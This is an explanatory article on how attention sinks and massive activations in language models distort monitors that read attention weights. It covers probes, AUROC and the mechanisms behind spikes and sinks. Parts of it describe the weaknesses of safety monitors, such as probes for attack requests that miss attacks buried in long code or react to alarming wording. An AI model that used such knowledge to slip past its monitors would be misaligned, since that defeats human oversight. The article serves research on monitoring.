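# How attention sinks and massive activations distort attention-based monitoring of language models

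## What a monitor can read from inside a language model

Attention-based monitoring is an attempt to catch a language model's errors or misbehaviour by reading its attention weights. These numbers set how much the model copies from each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) when it processes the next one. The usual targets are hallucinations (fluent statements with no support in the facts or the source text) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in, say, a web page, and that the model follows instead of its user's). The weights are convenient to monitor because the model already computes them, but much of the attention goes to a few tokens that have little to do with the question at hand.

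Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and a detector records the attention of one head at that word. A head is one of the hundreds or thousands of small units in the model that copy information between tokens. This one gave 90% of its attention to the first token of the text and split the other 10% among the words of the question. That measurement is consistent with two explanations. The model may have made little use of the question, which would make the answer suspect. Or other heads may have produced the answer, while this one played no part in it and would give the first token 90% of its attention on any text.

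Such heads are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. In the 405-billion-parameter version, 78% of the 16,128 heads do. In the much older GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small addition to the attention block that removes most of the effect. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, give the drop in the first token's share of attention as 46.7% to 4.8%, though they could not reproduce it in their own very small models.

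### One token through one layer

Following a single token through the model helps show what the 90% is a share of. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas used here, which are for the Llama family. Other open models differ mostly in detail.

At every point in the model, token number $t$ has a vector $h_t$ of $d$ numbers, its residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096. A layer begins by normalising this vector:

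$$\tilde h_t=\text{RMSNorm}(h_t)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_t}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert h_t\rVert$ is the vector's length, so whatever size $h_t$ had before, $\tilde h_t$ has length $\sqrt d$, which is 64 in this model (leaving aside a learned rescaling of each coordinate). Each head then multiplies the result by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t=\tilde h_t W_Q,\qquad k_t=\tilde h_t W_K,\qquad v_t=\tilde h_t W_V$$

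These are shorter vectors, of $d_{\text{head}}=128$ numbers each. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $t$. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

$A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, and the attention map $A$ is the table of all these weights for one head and one text. The softmax discards the absolute level of the scores and keeps only their differences. For example, if the scaled scores of four tokens are 4, 1, 0.5 and 0, the weights are about 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Scores of −6, −9, −9.5 and −10 give exactly the same weights. So a weight of 0.91 shows that the first token outscored the rest, but not whether anything in the text was a good match.

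The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $o_t=\sum_j A_{t,j}v_j$, or for all tokens at once

$$O=AV$$

where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. The layer joins the outputs of its $H$ heads end to end, multiplies them by another learned matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+[\,o_t^{(1)},\dots,o_t^{(H)}\,]\,W_O$$

Next comes the feed-forward block, which handles each token separately. It normalises the updated $h_t$ afresh and adds a second term:

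$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\big(\text{SiLU}(\tilde h_t W_{\text{gate}})\odot(\tilde h_t W_{\text{up}})\big)W_{\text{down}}$$

The three $W$s are learned matrices, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs and passes large positive ones almost unchanged. That completes a layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them. After the last, one more normalisation and one more matrix produce the logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary:

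$$y_t=\text{RMSNorm}(h_t)\,W_{\text{head}}$$

A softmax over $y_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token. An attention weight affects these probabilities only indirectly, through the value vectors, $W_O$ and all the later layers.

### Three families of signal

A monitor can tap this computation at the attention maps, at the residual stream or at the logits.

Attention maps are the largest of the three. For a text of 1,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes 1,024 maps of about 500,000 weights each, so every detector has to summarize them. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, compute the average attention that each token receives in each head. They keep the few largest averages from each head, join them across all heads and layers, and train a classifier on the result to predict hallucination.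 Their method, SinkProbe, needs the attention weights themselves, so in practice it requires an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation. It also needs software that keeps the weights, since the fastest attention code never stores the whole map. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, had to switch to a slower routine for this reason, but their attention-based monitor still added only 6% to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B.

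The most practically important example for the residual stream comes from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the vectors at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed monitors that Google now runs on live traffic. This method needs much the same access to the model as reading attention does, but the vectors are readily available, and the classifier costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read each request.

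Monitors that read logits need the least access to the model. The simplest detector flags tokens to which the model gave a low probability when it produced them; Bar-Shalom and colleagues use a similar one as a baseline. An outside auditor can run this detector through a provider's API only if the API returns those probabilities, which it may not do for every model. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters can differ from model to model. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user shows a working request for the 20 likeliest tokens at each step from GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error to expect from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

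### Probes and AUROC

Most of these detectors end in a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal quantities to predict a label such as "wrong answer". A linear probe computes

$$s=w\cdot x+b$$

where $x$ is the vector it reads, $w$ holds one learned weight per coordinate and $b$ is a learned offset. With three coordinates, $x=(1.2,\,-0.5,\,0.3)$, $w=(0.8,\,0.4,\,-1.0)$ and $b=-0.1$, the score is $0.96-0.20-0.30-0.10=0.36$. If the threshold is 0, the probe flags this answer. The training can be as plain as a subtraction: *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) takes the average vector of successful attempts at a problem, subtracts the average vector of failed ones, and uses the difference as $w$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fits $w$ by logistic regression. He first rescales every coordinate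 by its own spread, so that none dominates merely because its values are large.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (many papers write AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector of wrong answers gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four right answers scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all four right-answer scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than three of them. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

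AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and it doesn't show how many positive cases a monitor catches when false alarms must be rare. In the example, avoiding all false alarms requires a threshold above 0.8, where the detector catches one of the three wrong answers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also reports, beside each AUROC, the share of positive cases that a probe catches when it may raise false alarms on only 1% of the negatives. It leaves this entry blank for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false alarm would exceed the limit.

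### Four terms

An *attention sink* is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its meaning, most often the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure it with a sink score, the average weight that token $k$ receives in one head over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$s_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}A_{i,k}$$

They count a head as having a sink when the first token's score exceeds 0.3, which is true of 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B. Barbero and colleagues report 46% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, using a threshold of 0.8. The texts differed too, but a percentage of "sink heads" means little without its threshold. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of the field, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a sink must also contribute little relative to the attention it gets.

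*No-op attention* is attention placed on a token with a very small value vector, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

A *massive activation* is a single value in the residual stream that is hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values that LLaMA2-7B held at one layer for a short text. The largest they measured was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

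An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger or more variable than those of other coordinates, whether across many tokens or a few. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) define the term more narrowly, requiring a coordinate to rank among the most extreme 1% of values on at least half of all inputs. They found between 4 and 38 such coordinates in the last layer of the models they examined. This definition excludes the coordinates that hold massive activations, because those are extreme at only a handful of tokens.

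### Four questions to put to any signal

SinkProbe's scores predict hallucinations, but Binkowski and colleagues are clear that this is a correlation and does not show that sinks cause them. Changing a quantity and running the model again gives better evidence of whether it affects the output. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced each activation with its average over 100 other texts, accuracy did not change. The model needs these values, but their variation from one text to the next makes no measurable difference. Some kinds of oversight require a quantity that affects the output, but such an effect doesn't guarantee that the quantity contains information about the current answer.

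A signal should also not change when only the length or format of the text changes. Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads they counted as sinks tends to fall as texts get longer. In LLaMA3-8B it stayed at 91% on random tokens but dropped to zero when they repeated a single token. Length affects probes too. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks inside very long stretches of code. This is probably mostly because harmless tokens dilute the average. If 50 suspicious tokens score +4 and 50 harmless ones score −1, the average is +1.5, but with 9,950 harmless tokens it is about −1. A more elaborate probe, which scores every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, missed 3% of the long attacks.

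A monitor's signal may track the property of interest or something that tends to occur with it. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). As a control, he trained a classifier on the prompt text alone. On that set, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were not, so they had partly learned to detect alarming language. Without the text-only control, nobody could tell how much of a probe's score depended on the model's internals.

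Last, a detector trained on some models may not work on others. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained hallucination detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, for each of six models in turn. A residual-stream probe averaged an AUROC of 0.51, as did the lookback ratio, which compares a head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the response so far. Output probabilities reached 0.60. The probe's failure is unsurprising, since coordinate 700 need not represent the same thing in two different models. Heads turn out to be no better matched. On one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Probes transfer much better between related models. Tsatsos moved probes unchanged from four base models to successors trained from them, and AUROC on the original prompt set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.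 LEMON avoids the mismatch between unrelated models because its result does not depend on how a model numbers its heads. It combines attention maps with output probabilities and averaged 0.69 on the unseen models, so it still misranks about three in ten pairs of hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples.

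## How massive activations form and produce attention sinks

Attention sinks first drew wide notice as an engineering problem. A chatbot that runs for days cannot store the keys and values of every past token, so an obvious solution is to keep only the most recent ones. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, the model's perplexity was 5,158, about as bad as guessing among 5,158 equally likely tokens at each step. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. The content of those first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with four line breaks gave 5.60.

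Their explanation starts from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1, so its attention must go somewhere even when no token matches well, and almost every later token can attend to the first tokens. Removing those tokens removes most of the softmax's denominator. In the earlier example of four tokens with scaled scores of 4, 1, 0.5 and 0, deleting the first token raises the other weights about elevenfold, from 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

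Sun, Chen and colleagues then found that the tokens that draw the attention are those with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B, some words like "and" and "of" also have them. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear in the output of the second layer, and attention gathers on the tokens that have them from the third layer on.

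Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear in training only after effective optimisation on enough data. Sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters that computed attention weights with a sigmoid, which doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. These findings don't show whether massive activations cause sinks, or how the activations become so large.

### The life of a spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues give the most detailed account, having tracked the largest values in the residual stream through Llama and Qwen models. These values rise abruptly in one or two early blocks, stay almost level through the middle of the model, and fall back near the end. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds them, and the feed-forward block of layer 31, the second to last, adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, layer 7 adds the large values, and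 layers 35 and 36 (the last two) cancel them.

Whatever one block adds to the residual stream stays there until another block subtracts it, so the blocks in between don't have to maintain the values. The middle blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to these few coordinates than is already there. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had earlier traced the spikes in LLaMA2-7B to the weights. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ has extreme entries in the second layer and the last two layers, and these entries line up exactly with the coordinates that spike.

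### The quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward block can turn a moderate input into an enormous output because it multiplies two functions of the same vector. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th columns of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $w_{ik}$ for the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects hidden unit $i$ to output coordinate $k$. That coordinate of the block's output is

$$F(\tilde h)_k=\sum_i w_{ik}\,\text{SiLU}(\tilde h\cdot g_i)\,(\tilde h\cdot u_i).$$

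Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves the gate's values nearly unchanged for tokens that spike, so it drops out and leaves a quadratic form:

$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\sum_i w_{ik}(\tilde h\cdot g_i)(\tilde h\cdot u_i)=\tilde h\,S_k\,\tilde h^{\top},\qquad S_k=\tfrac12\sum_i w_{ik}\,(g_iu_i^{\top}+u_ig_i^{\top}).$$

A symmetric matrix such as $S_k$ has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_1,s_2,\dots$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, and in those terms the form is $\sum_j\lambda_j(\tilde h\cdot s_j)^2$. For an ordinary coordinate no eigenvalue stands out. For a coordinate that spikes, one of them is far larger than the rest, so a single term remains. Call its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ and its eigenvector $s$. Since $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$ and $s$ has length 1, their dot product is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, and

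$$F(\tilde h)_k\approx\lambda_k(\tilde h\cdot s)^2=\lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints the last step as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which doesn't follow from the line before it and understates the size of the effect. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. For a vector exactly along $s$, the output is $d\lambda_k$, which is 4,096 times as large in Llama 2 7B. The printed formula would give a ratio of only about 64, too small to explain the spikes that people measure.

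The coordinates that spike also share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions. This is consistent with figures from Sun, Chen and colleagues, in which the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 over 100 texts, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the magnitude of its mean, as expected if a single factor, $\cos^2\theta$, scales both values.

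### Why the first token and the full stop

To see which tokens point in the amplified direction, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

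These models have no marker for "first position" in the residual stream, because Llama applies its position code only to queries and keys. But the first token is the only one that has nothing to attend to except itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1 on its own value vector, and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map:

$$\text{Attn}(\tilde h_1)=\tilde h_1\sum_{\text{heads}}W_VW_O.$$

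This map is the same in every text, and on this account it steers the first token towards $s$. The algebra explains why the rest of the text makes no difference, but not why tens of thousands of different embeddings all end up close to one direction, which depends on the matrices that training produced.

Periods and newlines seem to develop massive activations because the model processes them much like a first token. Their embeddings are closely aligned with the learned rescaling in the early normalisation steps, so they come out of normalisation unusually large. Several early heads then attend from such a token mostly to itself, nearly as they would for a first token. This part of the account is less complete. If a period attends to itself regardless of what precedes it, every period in a text should spike, but in LLaMA2-7B only the first one does. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that delimiters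 are convenient because they carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information.

### From spike to sink

A massive activation cannot act on attention directly, because every attention block normalises its input first. The normalisation is what turns the spike into a sink. Take a token in LLaMA2-7B with the average values above, 2,557 and −1,507, and let its other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.2. Its length is about 2,968, nearly all of it from the two spikes. Dividing by this length and multiplying by $\sqrt d=64$ gives

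$$2557\to 55.1,\qquad -1507\to -32.5,\qquad 0.2\to 0.004.$$

In an ordinary token, the same 0.2 would be close to 1 after normalisation, so here normalisation has shrunk everything specific to this token by a factor of a few hundred. If another token's spikes are all 5% larger, their proportions are the same, and so the normalised vector is practically the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this by comparing the vectors of spike tokens. The vectors point in various directions before the early feed-forward block, and the cosine similarity between them is close to 1 after it.

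The key of such a token is then almost a constant of the model:

$$k_{\text{sink}}=\tilde h W_K\approx 55.1\,W_K[a]-32.5\,W_K[b],$$

where $W_K[a]$ and $W_K[b]$ are the two rows of $W_K$ that belong to the spiking coordinates. The keys of all spike tokens lie in a space of one or two dimensions, out of 128. Training can therefore shape a head so that its ordinary queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. That head has a sink. In other heads of the same model, the queries are about as close to ordinary keys, and no sink forms. An and colleagues saw the alignment at the level of single coordinates in the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, where coordinates 58 and 122 of queries and keys line up for the spike tokens.

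Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those for spike tokens are slightly positive. Only the gap matters. If the sink's scaled score exceeds those of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}.$$

To take 90% of a head's attention, the sink token needs an attention logit about 6.8 higher than the other tokens' logits in a 100-token text, and 9.1 higher in a 1,000-token text. A head with a fixed gap will therefore show a weaker sink in a longer text, which probably accounts for part of the length effect that Gu and colleagues measured.

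Because the sink's key is constant, any change in the sink's attention weight from one token to the next comes from the current token's query or from the other keys' scores. A monitor can therefore get some information about the current token from the sink weight, even though the sink token itself carries almost none.

### Sinks without spikes

To find out which parts of this process are necessary, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each) come to only 10 billion. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

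| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GELU feed-forward block | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Extra attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
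| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

"Pre-norm" is the usual arrangement, in which each block normalises its input and adds an unnormalised output to the residual stream. Sandwich norm also normalises the output, which cut the largest activation by a factor of seven but barely changed the sink ratio. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a spike in one coordinate can no longer shrink the others. The spikes almost disappeared, but the model had more sinks than the standard model, still at the first token. Massive activations are evidently one way to form a sink, and a model that can't use them forms sinks in another way.

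The extra norm guarantees less than the table suggests, because its learned rescaling removes any fixed limit on how much a block can add. Without the rescaling, each block could add at most $\sqrt d=64$ per coordinate, or 4,096 over all 64 blocks. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, report that activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, beyond the range of a common 16-bit number format. Investigators traced the problem to the norm at the layers' output.

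The quadratic amplifier explains only part of how spikes form. In the feed-forward rows, models with a purely linear feed-forward block, or none at all, still developed spikes of more than 600, which built up gradually over several layers. The multiplication in the usual design makes it easy to produce a spike in one step, but other designs produce smaller spikes without it.

Head dimension affected the sinks most. As it rose from 8 to 128, the sink ratio increased at every step, from 4.1% to 9.8%, 27.9%, 37.7% and 46.0%. This is consistent with the geometric explanation, in which a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. Total capacity also grew in that series, but with capacity fixed, the sink ratio still rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

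The last row appears to show the opposite pattern from DynamicTanh, with an enormous spike and few sinks, but it calls for more caution. These models received no training signal on the first 1,023 positions, and the sink ratio comes from 64-token texts, so the low ratio may partly reflect how the models behave at lengths they weren't trained on.

### Other accounts of how the spike starts

Two later papers examined the same early block and describe it differently. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears in layer 7. They attribute it to the feed-forward block together with the normalisation just before it. Before layer 7, the learned rescaling enlarges the first token about as much as the others. At layer 7 it enlarges the first token far more, because that token's content sits in the coordinates with the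 largest scaling factors. This adds a detail to the amplifier account and is consistent with it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the same scaling factors into $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, which is mathematically equivalent, so large factors help determine the direction $s$.

An attention sink can form before the massive activation does. In Shi and colleagues' attention maps, a sink is already visible in the attention of layer 7, which the model computes before that layer's feed-forward block produces the spike. They explain that the first token already had a rigid direction by then, which may well be right. But the early sink is hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that sinks are a consequence of the spike "rather than an artifact of the softmax operation". The DynamicTanh result is further evidence against that claim.

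In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection to the derivation above, which assumed that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. They tested this assumption on the first token in six models. If it held, the gate's values before and after SiLU would have a cosine similarity near 1 and about the same length. The similarity is 0.97 and the length ratio 0.81 in LLaMA-2-7B, which is tolerable, but they are 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. Of the six models, only LLaMA-2-7B roughly meets the assumption. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out their derivation for that model and said that the details differ in others.

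Mao and colleagues propose that a single input coordinate sets off the spike. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In one of their examples it has a value of 8.8 at the first token and lies between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. Suppose this coordinate has a large positive value $x$ and the rest are small. Hidden unit $j$ then receives roughly $x\,G_j$ at its gate and $x\,U_j$ on the other side, where $G_j$ and $U_j$ are its weights from that coordinate. SiLU passes the gate's value if $G_j$ is positive and suppresses it if $G_j$ is negative. With $c_j$ for the row of $W_{\text{down}}$ that unit $j$ writes to the output, this leaves

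$$F(\tilde h)\approx x^2\sum_{j:\,G_j>0}G_jU_j\,c_j.$$

The output is again quadratic, with some of the hidden units switched off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, unit 1417 accounts for almost all of this sum, and its output already has the shape of a massive activation. In the other five models, the sum comes mainly from two or three units. Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. The output spiked when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

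Their test of the link to attention supports a weaker claim than the one they make. In ten sentences, they overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token and measured that token's sink score in the next layer. The score stayed near 0.89 at any value above −2.5 and dropped to 0.46 only when they lowered the value to about −7.5. Values above −2.5 include zero and those found at ordinary tokens, so removing the supposed trigger was not enough to weaken the sink. Either other coordinates can also set off the spike, or the sink survives without it. Part of the remaining 0.46 would also be there without a sink, since evenly spread attention in a ten-token sentence would give the first token a score of 0.29.

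GPT-2's attention sink has different parts from Llama's, which is another reason not to generalise from Llama. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the 124-million-parameter version, which adds a learned position vector to each token and a constant bias to each query. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the first position vector into massive activations, and the query bias of nearly every head in the later layers aligns with the resulting key. In the unmodified model, the first token gets 0.563 of the attention from later tokens. Replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced this to 0.017, and setting the query biases to zero reduced it to 0.251. Erasing the first token's own embedding left it almost unchanged at 0.561. Many newer models have no query bias or no learned position vectors but still have sinks.

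In these studies, an early block enlarges a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state, and attention heads learn to match the key those coordinates produce. The near-linear gate, the single trigger coordinate and the query bias each describe only some of the models.

### What sinks are for

A structure that training builds again and again, out of different parts, probably has some use. Barbero and colleagues argue that it protects the model from mixing its tokens too thoroughly. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after enough rounds of averaging, all the vectors look alike. They bound how strongly a small change in token $i$ can affect the final vector of token $j$:

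$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial h_j^{\text{final}}}{\partial h_i^{\text{start}}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{routes }i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of the attention weights of all heads for one step of the route (plus a term for a token that stays where it is). If a route makes three steps between ordinary tokens, with a weight of 0.3 each, the product of the weights is 0.027. If sinks take 90% of the attention away from each step, each weight drops to 0.03 and the product is a thousand times smaller. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out effects that come from changes in the weights.

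Barbero and colleagues' evidence is suggestive. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the special token that opens every text. Larger Llama 3.1 models also have more sinks, as the argument predicts. But the Gemma result has another possible explanation. In small models that they trained with the opening token always in first place, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which indicates that the models were failing generally. If Gemma 7B reacts similarly, the extra spreading could be a symptom of that failure.

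Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead regard massive activations, and their appearance at the same tokens as sinks, as by-products of the pre-norm design, because they could suppress either the activations or the sinks without raising perplexity. They think sinks are useful because they let a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. A model largely stops forming sinks when each head has an explicit gate, a small learned factor that can reduce the head's output.

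The two groups also disagree about context length. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context of 128 tokens but many more at longer contexts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the sink ratio was 42.1% with a maximum context of 256 tokens and 46.0% with 4,096. The models differ about sixtyfold in size and also in training budget, so it is not yet clear which result holds more generally.

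The strictest argument that attention sinks are necessary is a proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026). It considers a task in which one token of each text is a trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the opening one when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Heads in real models do similar things. For example, Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening token.

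The proof uses the fact that at an ordinary position the attention weights sum to 1 but the output has to be zero. The model can't map all ordinary tokens to zero, because it needs their content to compute the average when the trigger comes. So the weight has to go to the opening token, which has no content in this task. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a one-layer softmax model with small enough error must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, give the opening token a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one such position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task with no weight on the opening token at those positions. It replaces the softmax with $\max(0,\text{score})$ divided by the number of tokens, so all the weights can be zero at once.

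The theorem covers only one artificial task and attention-only models. It doesn't apply to architectures that give a head another way to contribute nothing, and it doesn't involve massive activations. Within those limits, it agrees with the training experiments better than the words "necessary" and "by-product" suggest. A softmax head that should sometimes contribute nothing needs a harmless place to put its attention, and models often create that place with a massive activation. Such heads may be useful partly because they limit the mixing of tokens.

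Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, disputes the last point and argues that massive activations have a function. He split the residual stream of small models (160 and 290 million parameters) into a scratchpad and a protected channel from which the model reads its answer. An outlier still formed in the protected channel, concentrated on the first token, which should not have happened if massive activations were a workaround for storing information safely in a crowded stream. In the larger model, the average size of the channel's most extreme coordinate was 7 times that of the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in the standard design.

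These ratios are small compared with the thousands seen in large models, and in Vemula's standard 290-million-parameter model the outlier was no stronger on the first token than elsewhere, so it may not be the same phenomenon. The ratio also fell to 6.8 in his comparison model, which normalises queries and keys, with hardly any concentration on the first token and no meaningful loss of performance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs the spike.

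A trained model can depend on something that it could have been trained to do without. Shi and colleagues showed this with a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by zeroing coordinates of the first token's input to attention in every layer from the seventh on. Zeroing a tenth of the coordinates slightly raised the model's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4% to 64.9%, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9%. But when they fine-tuned the model with all the coordinates zeroed, it scored 62.2%.

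## Why a high attention weight can mean that a head does nothing

A softmax head has no direct way to ignore the whole text, because its attention weights must sum to 1. If the text has ten tokens and they all match the current query equally badly, each still gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this "attention underload".

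Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no token is relevant to the head's function. In no-op attention, the head puts most of its weight on one token whose value vector is too small to add much to the output, so the attention map shows a very strong focus on a token that has little effect.

### From BERT's separator to dormant heads

Researchers described this behaviour four years before anyone used the term "attention sink". BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, marks the end of each passage with a separator token. For *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia extracts through BERT and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separators. Evenly spread attention would have given them about 1/64.

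Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Heads with a recognisable function attended to the separator when that function didn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs with 87% accuracy, and most words that aren't nouns attend to the separator in that head. The evidence is against another possible explanation, that the separator stores a summary of the passage for other heads to read. The separator would have to attend broadly to the passage to collect that summary, but it gave more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

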